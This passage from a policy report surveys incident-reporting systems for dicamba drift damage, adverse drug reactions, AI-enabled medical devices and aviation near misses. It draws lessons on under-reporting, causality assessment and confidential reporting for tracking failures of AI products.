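Only the 2020 estimate used a separate count of the damage. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) recorded incidents of drift in its 2018 survey of soybean growers' farming practices, and EPA compared these incidents with the reports in its own files.

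A survey makes this possible because it reaches people who never complained. Suppose that researchers question 1,000 growers, chosen at random from 100,000, and 50 of them have had one incident each. That suggests 5,000 incidents among all growers. If the agency received 200 reports from the same growers in the same season, then

under-reporting factor = incidents estimated from the survey / incidents reported = 5,000 / 200 = 25

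The numbers in this example are invented, but EPA did find a factor of 25. The method works only if both counts cover the same crop, period and kind of incident. Mistakes in the survey also affect the result, for example if growers blame dicamba for an injury that another herbicide caused. The result may not hold for other years. Tindall and colleagues had no newer survey for 2021, and judged from meetings with states and scientists that under-reporting was probably similar.

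The figures of one in 25 and one in five are compatible because they describe different stages of reporting. A complaint to a state department still has to reach EPA, and some may be lost on the way.

Reports can also go missing inside a company. US law requires pesticide manufacturers to tell EPA about harmful effects they learn of. When EPA reminded them of this in 2021, one manufacturer produced reports it had left out of its official count, a possible shortfall of 20% or more. EPA suspected that the company's procedures were partly to blame. A grower who had already told a company employee about damage might still have to call the incident hotline before the company counted it, and some growers may never have called.

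### Why complaints fell in 2018

By mid-July 2018, the weed scientists estimated 1.1 million acres of injured soybeans, down from 2.5 million at about the same time in 2017. Some of this improvement was real. In Arkansas, which had effectively banned the products during the growing season, complaints fell from 986 to 200. But in the eight states that planted the most soybeans, they fell only from 1,287 to 1,064. Robert Hartzler of Iowa State University asked the university's field agronomists how the injured area in Iowa compared with 2017. Half thought it was similar, and the rest were split between more and less.

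There were also fewer soybeans vulnerable to dicamba in 2018. Monsanto's dicamba-tolerant seed covered 56 million acres of soybeans and cotton that year, twice as many as the year before, and some farmers planted it to protect themselves from their neighbours' spraying. Of roughly 90 million acres of soybeans, at least 63 million were vulnerable in 2017, but perhaps only 40 million in 2018. The injured area could therefore shrink even if drift did not decrease.

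The 2018 estimates covered only 18 of the 34 states where farmers could use the products. Bradley noted that some states had been unwilling to take part. He did not give their reasons, but scientists who spoke about the damage had been under pressure since 2017. Monsanto executives repeatedly called Bradley's supervisors, and he believed they were unhappy with what he was saying. Partridge denied that the company was attacking him. When Arkansas regulators proposed their ban, Monsanto sued them. It also urged them to disregard information from Jason Norsworthy, a weed scientist at the University of Arkansas, because he had recommended a rival company's product to farmers. Bradley found it harder still when people he had known for years in Missouri farming told him his work was bad for the state's agriculture. An extension agent who criticised a popular AI product might face similar criticism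 from clients.

A state that sends no figures can easily appear to have no damage. In 2021 some of the farm groups, state agencies and others who wrote to EPA in support of dicamba said that incidents were down or absent in their states. Yet Tindall and colleagues note that few reports came from Georgia, Louisiana and Mississippi, even though farmers there used the products widely. They were also sceptical of manufacturers' claims that incidents had fallen, because each company typically investigated only its own products. The best-selling product had changed in about 70% of states between 2020 and 2021, so a company could receive fewer complaints simply because it had lost customers.

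The best evidence on why farmers stay silent comes from a slightly later survey, cited by Tindall and colleagues, of nearly 300 Midwestern growers of speciality crops such as fruit and vegetables. About 45% had some damage from herbicide drift in 2020, but only 6% reported damage every time they found it. When asked why they did not report it, 51% said they were worried about relations with neighbours, 40% saw no benefit in reporting, 32% thought the consequences for the offender were not meaningful and 26% could not identify the source. Only 10% mentioned time or paperwork, so a simpler form alone would probably have made little difference.

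Some growers also risked losing money by reporting drift. Crop insurance may exclude drift as a form of pollution, and in the drought of 2021 growers may have feared that a drift complaint would give the insurer a reason to refuse a drought claim. Organic growers could lose their certification. The survey did not list fear of losing dicamba as a reason for not reporting, but this may have mattered to soybean and cotton growers, who had few other herbicides that worked on resistant weeds after the crop had come up. A farmer with damage from a neighbour's spraying might need the same product the following week.

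### What the figures did in court

On 31 October 2018 EPA extended the approvals for two years. In its decision, EPA noted that state officials, university researchers and some growers thought complaints understated the damage, while "others" thought the damage might be over-reported. EPA took no position on who was right. The National Family Farm Coalition and three other groups challenged the decision in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

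The law required EPA to weigh the economic, social and environmental costs of the products against their benefits. The judges had to decide whether "substantial evidence" supported EPA's conclusion, meaning evidence a reasonable person might accept as adequate. In June 2020 they ruled that EPA lacked such evidence and cancelled the approvals.

One of the court's reasons was EPA's neutrality about under-reporting. Fletcher traced EPA's word "others" to a footnote that cited only Monsanto's paper. The evidence of under-reporting included Hartzler's survey of extension agronomists, the Indiana official's estimate, and a presentation in which Reuben Baris, the acting head of EPA's herbicide branch, acknowledged that not all damage was reported to the states. The court also faulted EPA for refusing to estimate the damage, which EPA had called "potential" and "alleged" even though Baris had presented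 Bradley's figure of 3.6 million acres as fact. It said EPA had ignored other problems too, including the likelihood that farmers would not follow the label and the conflicts between neighbours.

The court was asking whether EPA had properly weighed the costs, so the evidence did not need to prove that one farmer's dicamba had injured another farmer's field, and none of it could have. It was enough that informed people had estimated the damage, even roughly. It also helped that they had written the estimates down, which gave the judges much more to cite, and that EPA had them before it made its decision. Much of the evidence consisted of emails, newsletters and press articles that people had forwarded to Baris and other officials.

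The ruling still came in the fourth growing season after the products went on sale. EPA then let farmers use up what they had already bought.

### The approvals since 2020

Less than five months after the ruling, EPA approved over-the-top dicamba again, this time for five years. The new labels set final spraying dates, widened the buffers around fields and required an additive that reduces evaporation. EPA received nearly 3,500 reports of damage in 2021, and its *Dicamba 2021 Report on Dicamba Incidents* concluded that the number, severity and geographic extent of incidents had changed little. The agency did not withdraw the products, but in 2022 and 2023 it approved tighter limits for several states at the manufacturers' request.

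A federal court in Arizona cancelled these approvals in February 2024 because EPA had issued them without first giving the public notice and a chance to comment (Judge Bury, 2024, *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). Although the ruling was procedural and did not depend on how much damage dicamba had done, it matters for reporting because a comment period lets injured growers and their advisers put evidence on the record.

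According to the National Agricultural Law Center, over-the-top dicamba had no approval for the 2024 and 2025 growing seasons. On 6 February 2026, EPA approved three products for the 2026 and 2027 seasons. The new rules halve the maximum yearly dose, double the required amount of additive, and ban spraying when the temperature will reach 95°F (35°C). EPA also promises to monitor incident reports and review all the data after two seasons.

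Two weeks later, the groups that had won in 2020 returned to the Ninth Circuit with National Family Farm Coalition's *Petition for Review* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Environmental Groups Sue EPA for Greenlighting Dicamba Herbicide* (2026) quotes them as calling the new approval "in many ways more permissive than past approvals". In July, Hickman's *Analysis-Pesticide makers stack wins against US environmental, public health groups* (2026) listed the approval among the pesticide industry's recent successes.

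Bayer had a say in the new rules before the public did. *Documents* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups in the lawsuit, describes government records the campaigners obtained. In May 2025 EPA offered Bayer two ways to limit evaporation. One banned spraying above 85°F, and the other allowed it up to 95°F on a reduced area. Bayer chose the second, and the final rules closely resemble it.

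In the same press release, Bill Freese of the Center for Food Safety, another of the groups, says that observers in the Midwest saw as much drift damage in 2026 as ever, or more, but he gives no figures. EPA's own review will rely partly on incident reports, although the agency once estimated that it received only one report for every 25 incidents. Unless someone repeats the comparison with a survey, a low number of reports after the 2027 season could mean either that the new rules work or that growers have given up reporting.

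## Medicines and medical devices: from single reports to a safety signal

Bradley had to assemble the count of dicamba damage state by state during the growing season, whereas medicine has permanent systems for such counts. Most date from the years after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in thousands of babies around 1960. Regulators need these systems because clinical trials are too small to find rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including no such injury. Patients, doctors and pharmacists then see the first cases after the drug is approved.

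### From a rash to a world database

Suppose a woman develops a rash five days after she starts an antibiotic. The rash is an adverse event, which means anything harmful that happens after a patient takes a drug, whatever the cause. Once somebody thinks the antibiotic may have caused it, it is a suspected adverse drug reaction. The woman, her doctor or her pharmacist can report it. In Britain they would all use the Yellow Card scheme, run by the medicines regulator, the MHRA. In the United States they would use MedWatch, the reporting programme of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Wei and Heim give MedWatch as an example of one system with different formats for different reporters. If they complain to the manufacturer instead, the manufacturer must pass serious cases on to the regulator.

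The national authority stores the report in its own database and sends a copy, without the patient's name, to VigiBase, the World Health Organization database run by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. Pooling reports helps most with rare reactions, because one case in each of three countries looks like chance until somebody sees all three together.

Regulators accept a report as valid if it has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse event. The patient's initials, age or sex is enough, because the aim is only to establish that the patient exists. The authority should be able to contact the reporter with questions. A report that "several people at our clinic felt dizzy on this drug" is not valid, because it describes no particular patient.

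People who report a reaction do not have to prove that the drug caused it. If regulators demanded proof, they would reject the first reports of any new reaction, much as Plantwise would have lost its first armyworm records if it had deleted every implausible one. However, a valid report can be nearly useless if it leaves out dates. "Woman, 54, antibiotic, rash" includes a patient, a product and an event, but does not show whether the rash began before or after the first tablet.

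### What regional centres add

In some countries, reports pass through a regional centre before reaching the national database. These centres are the closest match in medicine to a network of local advisers. France has 31 of them. *Dedicated mobile application for drug adverse reaction reporting by patients*, the plan for a French trial, explains that a regional centre assesses every report, however it arrives, before entering it in the database. Staff first code the reaction in MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms, so that "hives" and "nettle rash" count as the same reaction. They then judge how likely it is that the drug caused it.

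French centres also answer questions about medicines, which may be their most useful feature as a model for reporting AI failures. A doctor who phones to ask whether an antibiotic could explain a rash gets advice about the patient, and the centre learns of a case that the doctor might never have reported on a form. The staff can ask about dates and other medicines while the doctor still has the notes open. An extension agent who helps a farmer with a bad answer from a chatbot is in much the same position as the centre's staff.

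Other countries divide the work differently. Britain's regional Yellow Card centres mainly train local health workers and encourage them to report, since the reports go straight to the MHRA. The Netherlands has one national centre, Lareb, a foundation independent of both the regulator and drug companies. Its staff assess reports from professionals and the public and reply to the people who sent them. For medical devices, the nearest American equivalent is MedSun. FDA (2026) describes it as a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that report device problems through a secure online system and help the agency understand them.

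Most studies of the effects of regional centres compare the number of reports before and after a change, which is weak evidence. *A comparative analysis of adverse drug reactions* (Nam, Nam and colleagues, 2015) compared the ten months before a centre opened at a Korean university hospital with the ten months after. Reports rose from 420 to 1,265, and the share sent by nurses rose from 8.8% in 2012 to 29.4% after the centre opened. The centre very probably caused some of this increase, but the study had no comparison hospital, and reporting was also growing elsewhere in Korea.

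A Tanzanian programme of training and encouragement produced a much larger and more uneven rise. According to *Effectiveness of a structured stimulated spontaneous safety monitoring of medicines reporting program*, reports from the Dar es Salaam region rose from 20 to 11,637, of which one hospital sent 11,430. Three other hospitals were regional centres whose staff had received the training, but they saw no improvement, so official status and training were evidently not enough. A jump in reports can simply mean that people have started looking for problems, since the medicines in Dar es Salaam had not become hundreds of times more dangerous.

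Hospitals that collect reports may also do little with them. *Assessment of the state of pharmacovigilance in the South-South zone of Nigeria* covers six large hospitals, which each received between 0 and 26 reports in a year. None acknowledged reports or sent feedback, and only one judged whether the drugs had caused the reactions.

There is less evidence on the quality of reports. Salvador, Monteiro and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of Spontaneous Reports of Adverse Drug Reactions*, sorted the reports that reached a regional unit in central Portugal into well, slightly and poorly documented ones. This grading measures how complete the reports are. Researchers would also need to compare them with reports from a region without a unit to find out how much of that completeness is due to the unit's staff.

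### How many reactions go unreported

To estimate under-reporting, researchers search intensively for reactions in one place, for example by reading the notes of every patient on a ward. They then check how many of those reactions anyone had reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed studies of this type in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* reports that the 37 studies, from 12 countries, gave 43 estimates of the share of reactions that went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half ran from 82% to 98%.

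At the median, people reported about one reaction in 17. They reported one in six where 82% of reactions went unreported, and only one in 50 where 98% did. Multiplying an official count by 17 could therefore easily give an estimate three times too high or too low.

Doctors under-report serious reactions too. In general practice they reported these somewhat better than other reactions, but the hospital studies found high under-reporting even for serious ones. In studies of one specific serious reaction to one specific drug, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%.

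Later figures vary widely by place. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin detach and many patients die. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. In a study at a single Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Doctors are unlikely to miss either kind of case, so the difference probably reflects local reporting habits more than severity.

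*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that strongly linked under-reporting to what professionals know and believe. Some doctors think they must be sure a drug caused the reaction before they report it. Others don't report because they fear a lawsuit, although several countries legally protect health-care safety reports. Patients often didn't know that a reporting system existed or were confused about how it worked, according to a review of 21 studies described in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*. Those who did report often wanted to spare other patients the same experience.

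Beliefs can change when somebody visits in person. Maria Teresa Herdeiro and Adolfo Figueiras, who both worked on the 2023 review, had earlier run randomised trials with doctors in northern Portugal. In the first, published in 2006, group sessions at the doctors' workplaces raised reporting roughly tenfold compared with doctors who had no session. The effect was strongest in the first four months and then weakened. In a later trial, workshops raised reporting about fourfold over 20 months, while phone calls made almost no difference. These results are encouraging for advisory networks, whose staff already meet their clients in person, but the weakening effect means that somebody has to pay for repeat visits.

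The French trial tests a cheaper method, a mobile app that lets people with multiple sclerosis report reactions themselves. The trial was also designed to count doctors' reports, because patients who use the app might prompt their doctors to report more.

### Did the drug cause the reaction?

A valid report establishes only that the event followed the drug. Causality assessment is a structured judgement of how likely the drug is to have caused the event. One widely used method is the Naranjo scale, which Canadian researchers introduced in 1981. It has ten questions, and an unknown answer always scores zero. The last column of the table shows the scores for the woman with the rash. Her rash faded when she stopped the antibiotic, but she also had a viral infection that could have caused the rash.

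| Question | Yes | No | The woman's rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports link this reaction to the drug? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes, +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Not tried, 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Yes, −1 |
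| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried, 0 |
| Did a test find the drug at a toxic level in the body? | +1 | 0 | Not tested, 0 |
| Did it get worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Dose unchanged, 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | Unknown, 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes, a doctor saw it, +1 |

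Her total is 4, which makes the antibiotic a possible cause. A total of 9 or more means a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

Specialists call stopping the drug "dechallenge" and restarting it "rechallenge". Rechallenge carries more points because recovery after stopping may be a coincidence. A viral rash would have faded within days anyway, but a second rash straight after a second course is much less likely to be a coincidence. If the woman took the antibiotic again and the rash returned, her score would rise to 6, making the antibiotic a probable cause. If a test also ruled out the virus, the answer about other causes would change from −1 to +2, for a total of 9, making the antibiotic a definite cause. If she took the drug again and the rash did not return, her score would fall to 3.

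Doctors seldom restart a suspect drug on purpose, because the second reaction could be worse than the first. Many cases are therefore rated only possible or probable. The points are also a convention, and nobody can convert a total of 6 into a percentage chance. Two assessors may disagree about whether the virus is a plausible alternative cause, which alone can shift the total by three points.

Rechallenge is much safer with a chatbot, since an adviser can ask the same question again without hurting anyone. But the result is harder to interpret, because the answer can vary from one try to the next, as it did for GROW's testers. If a chatbot gives a particular bad answer one time in five, an adviser who repeats the question three times will miss it about half the time. The developer may also have changed the model in the meantime.

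### Comparing reports with other reports

A regulator with thousands of reports can't examine each one in this depth, so analysts look for combinations of drug and event that turn up more often than expected. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention an event with the share among the reports on all other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

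The four letters stand for numbers of reports, as in this invented example:

| | Mention the event | Do not mention it | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 300 | d = 29,700 | 30,000 |

The event appears in 12/200 = 0.06 of the reports on this drug and in 300/30,000 = 0.01 of the reports on the others, so PRR = 0.06/0.01 = 6. If the drug were like the rest, only about two of its 200 reports would mention the event. Analysts often treat a combination as a signal if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 suggests that the excess is more than chance. This example easily meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared of about 44.

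A signal is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how often patients have the event, because the formula does not include the number of patients who took the drug. In the example, 6% of the reports mention the event, but nobody knows what share of patients had it. The 12 known cases would be 0.06% of patients if 20,000 people took the drug, and 0.0006% if two million did. The true share is probably higher in both cases, by an unknown amount, because of under-reporting.

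The PRR can also change when the danger does not. If a newspaper article leads 20 more patients to recognise and report the event, the drug has 32 such reports out of 220 and its PRR rises to 14.5. Publicity about a different drug lowers the first drug's PRR. If the other drug attracts 600 extra reports of the same event, the comparison group's share nearly triples and the first drug's original PRR falls to about 2. Another 200 reports of unrelated nausea from the first drug would halve its original PRR to 3.

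Duplicate reports can create a signal from very few cases. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same rash. If the 12 reports in the example describe only four patients, with three reports each, merging the duplicates leaves four cases in 192 reports. The PRR then drops to 2.1, close to the threshold. Duplicates are hard to match once patients' names are removed, which is another reason to have a local centre whose staff know the cases.

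Counts from different places are even harder to compare. *Challenges and Innovations in Pharmacovigilance and Signal Management During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a country of about 10 million people that sent one manufacturer as many reports of events after vaccination as countries of 70 million, 90 million and even more than 300 million. Countries differed in how much effort they put into collecting reports and in which groups of people they collected them from.

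After finding a signal, analysts read the individual reports and look for other explanations. If the concern remains, they turn to data that show how many people took the drug, such as the health records of everyone who took it. The PRR doesn't require figures on use, which could make it practical for AI, where developers know how many people use a chatbot but outsiders generally don't. Analysts could compare the share of reports on one chatbot that mention a wrong pesticide dose with the share for all other chatbots. They would need a large pool of reports, though, and advisers would have to describe the same failure in the same terms.

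### AI-enabled medical devices

AI products that are regulated as medical devices already have a reporting system of this kind. US rules require manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain events involving medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again, so the system covers some near misses. For decades these reports went into a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

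In March 2026 FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace MAUDE and six other databases. The seven databases had together handled about six million reports a year. The agency first expected to include devices by the end of May, but its *eMDR System Enhancements* later gave the date as 27 July. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the duty to report has not changed. It predicts that more people will misread the data, because the new platform publishes reports almost immediately and can turn them into charts.

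*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 MAUDE reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. These counts do not show that either product is unsafe, because MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, and the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Conversely, a remote patient monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts.

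Many reports lacked basic facts. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the reports on AI devices, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. This is a serious gap because AI may work well in one hospital and badly in another. Manufacturers had often asked for missing information and received no reply. A local adviser who already knows the reporter would have a better chance of getting an answer.

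The labels on the reports could also mislead. MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Both deaths in the sample were of people who used the glucose monitor, but their relatives gave no indication that it was involved. One injury report concerned a patient whose heart analysis had wrongly come back negative, a mistake the manufacturer traced to a human analyst rather than the software.

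Reuters searched more recent reports for its February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, and found at least 1,401 from 2021 to October 2025 on products that FDA lists as using AI. At least 115 of these mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may concern parts that any device has, but someone filing a report who sees only a wrong result may not know that an algorithm produced it.

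The most striking case is TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more, which described injuries to at least 10 people. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. That is a fair point about any single report, but it doesn't explain the increase. Surgeons may have used TruDi far more often in the later years, lawsuits may have drawn attention to it, and FDA sometimes receives several reports on one incident. The number of TruDi operations before and after 2021 would help show whether greater use explains the increase.

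Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to the way the data appeared on screen or to confused users, and declined to explain each incident fully. Outsiders cannot check Medtronic's conclusion, just as they cannot check Monsanto's figures on label violations. The FDA may also find it harder to check, because about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for such questions left or lost their jobs in 2025.

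Serious problems can also come to light without any reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source on 826 of the devices, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. The search may have missed some reports filed under other names.

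Ren and colleagues also estimated how the risk of recall varied with the kind of problem reported. The risk at any given time was about 3.3 times as high for problems with how people used the device, and about 3.1 times as high for reports with too little information to classify. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges from just under 1 (no difference) to more than 10. Still, manufacturers had recalled nine of the 18 devices with reports in the "insufficient information" category, which is a reason to keep vague reports.

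### Failures that the form cannot express

Reporters describe device problems with standard codes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). In an example from its coding guide (IMDRF, 2026), AI software that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays misses it in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. The code for the device problem is "False Negative Result", which would fit a faulty laboratory test equally well. Codes that mention AI appear only in the part on the investigation, which found that the training data had included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. A hospital could hardly have discovered that on its own. A search for the AI codes will therefore find only cases in which an investigation has already attributed the problem to the AI.

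The guide's example also has five codes for the effects on the patient's health, but the paper form that hospitals may still use has space for only one code of each type, according to FDA. The codes for device problems are not changing quickly, as the latest release notes list 43 revised terms and no new ones (IMDRF, 2026).

Another example in the guide shows how much a user can contribute. A patient's glucose monitor read 9.0 mmol/L while a separate blood meter twice read 21.0. The patient never returned the monitor but supplied the log from its app. The log was enough for the manufacturer to confirm the fault, but not to find its cause.

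Even a better list of codes would miss some AI failures, because they are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be right, since it also implied a 20% chance of that. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is wrong. A report that must begin with one identifiable patient cannot show this kind of error, or that a device makes more errors for one ethnic group or age group than for another.

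The form also has no place for gradual changes. In concept drift, the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the outcome changes, for example when a hospital moves a triage tool tested on general patients into intensive care. In covariate shift, that relationship stays the same but the patients differ, as when a device trained on obese younger men is used on older men who are not obese. In both cases the device may get steadily worse without malfunctioning in the legal sense. Doctors may also stop using a tool that does not help them, and nobody has a reason to report that.

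Even an ordinary software error can be hard to recognise as a reportable event. Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events* notes that software mostly harms patients indirectly. With the pneumonia software, for example, the patient got worse because treatment came late.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell FDA every quarter about significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. They also propose that manufacturers compare pairs of similar patients, to catch a device that gives them very different results. For example, a skin cancer detector that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin may wrongly flag harmless moles on pale patients. A clinic that saw both patients in such a pair might notice the discrepancy, though neither patient would. The proposal's weakness,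 which Babic and colleagues acknowledge, is that a device's patients can change without the manufacturer's knowledge. The clinic's staff are more likely to notice such a change.

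## Aviation and patient safety: confidential reports to an independent body

Pilots and nurses can have reasons not to report a near miss, like doctors who fear a lawsuit if they report a drug reaction. A pilot may have to admit breaking a rule, and a nurse may have to describe a colleague's mistake. American aviation deals with this by sending reports to an agency that cannot punish anyone. American hospitals can send theirs to outside organisations whose files courts can rarely obtain.

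The aviation system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots, but that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

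The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA, which does aviation research but does not regulate airlines, to take over. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA did this because it recognised that its power to enforce the rules would make people distrust the programme. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with money from the FAA.

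### From a pilot's form to an alert

Suppose a pilot misreads a faded marking and taxis onto a closed part of an airport. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. The pilot fills in a form, online or on paper, with a strip at the top for name and address. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, so they can tell an odd event from a routine one. If the hazard is urgent, they can issue an alert without the pilot's name.

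The analysts also look for other reports of the same event, perhaps from the controller on duty, and combine them into one record. They sort every report into broad categories but select only some for full analysis and the public database. An analyst describes each selected event in standard codes, sometimes after phoning the pilot to clear up details. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of the report, removes anything that could identify the pilot, and destroys the original.

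This order of steps allows follow-up while preserving confidentiality. NASA knows who the pilot is for as long as it has questions, and afterwards it has no name to disclose. However, nobody can go back to the pilot if a similar report raises a new question two years later. An analyst who handled AI failures this way would need to get the product's version and the exact question and answer before removing the reporter's name.

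NASA does not check whether a report is true, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. It passes the information to organisations that can investigate, such as an airport or the FAA, but cannot make them act.

### Protection with conditions

The FAA gives people who file safety reports two protections. The first is a regulation, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, which bars the agency from using a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a criminal offence.

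But the FAA may hear of the pilot's mistake from somebody else, such as the controller. In that case it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The pilot broke the rule by accident.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
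- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The returned strip is the proof required by the last condition. The waiver is a strong incentive to report, but it probably also affects what people report. Pilots have the most to gain from filing a form when somebody else may have noticed the mistake. The waiver covers only the FAA's penalties, so an employer could still discipline the pilot.

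A similar waiver would be hard to offer to most AI users. A shop owner who follows a chatbot's bad advice on pricing has usually broken no rule, so a regulator has no penalty to waive. The owner is more likely to worry about embarrassment or an angry customer.

### What came of two million reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Researchers can still use reports that did not lead to an alert if they are in the database.

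The best-documented changes are small. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge the X painted on a stretch of closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA promised to correct the charts within weeks.

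NASA also says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. The reports' influence on such a rule is difficult to determine, and NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents the system prevented.

NASA's reputation alone is not enough to make such a system work. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. The FAA had involved airlines and unions in designing ASRS from early on. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

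### Warnings that nobody acted on

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate aviation, then looked at what people had reported before the collision.

Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, found that six reporting systems, including ASRS, had received an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The reports described several problems that later featured in the accident, such as helicopters flying too high and controllers covering two positions at once.

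According to aircraft position data, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within 500 feet of each other about 67 times a year between 2018 and early 2025, and within 1,000 feet nearly 800 times a year. These figures are not strictly comparable with the number of reports, because there was no standard definition of a close encounter. Even so, people evidently reported only a fraction of the close encounters.

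Eighteen reports a year should still have been enough to prompt a review of the helicopter route. Price found that the people who could have used the information knew little about it, partly because each system had its own rules about who could see its data. Helicopter operators did not know when their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. The army's own system contained no records of near misses.

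The FAA had other chances to notice the danger. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the agency could not produce records of the annual helicopter route reviews its own rules required. A contractor who assessed the control tower had raised concerns about the routes with the tower's manager, and the FAA did not adopt a working group's proposed changes to the route. The NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations.

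An independent receiving body can therefore collect good reports and still fail to prevent an accident. It also needs someone with the power to fix the problem, and preferably a rule requiring that person to respond. ASRS often gets replies to its alerts, as it did from Los Angeles, but it cannot demand them.

### Hospital reports that courts cannot see

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can share reports with patient safety organisations, which are mostly private bodies that the US health department has approved to collect and analyse them. The Act protects these reports from disclosure, unlike the FAA's waiver, which protects a person from a penalty.

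Suppose an AI tool summarises a patient's notes but leaves out a penicillin allergy, and a nurse notices just before giving the drug. The nurse tells the hospital's safety team, which investigates and sends an account to its patient safety organisation. That account is "patient safety work product", which is privileged, so with narrow exceptions nobody can obtain it for a lawsuit or use it as evidence in court. It is also confidential, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it without permission may be fined.

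The privilege does not cover the patient's ordinary medical record. If the nurse had given the penicillin and the patient had sued, the patient's lawyer could have obtained the chart and questioned the nurse under oath, but could not have obtained the hospital's analysis of why the summary was wrong, even if it was the clearest explanation anyone had written.

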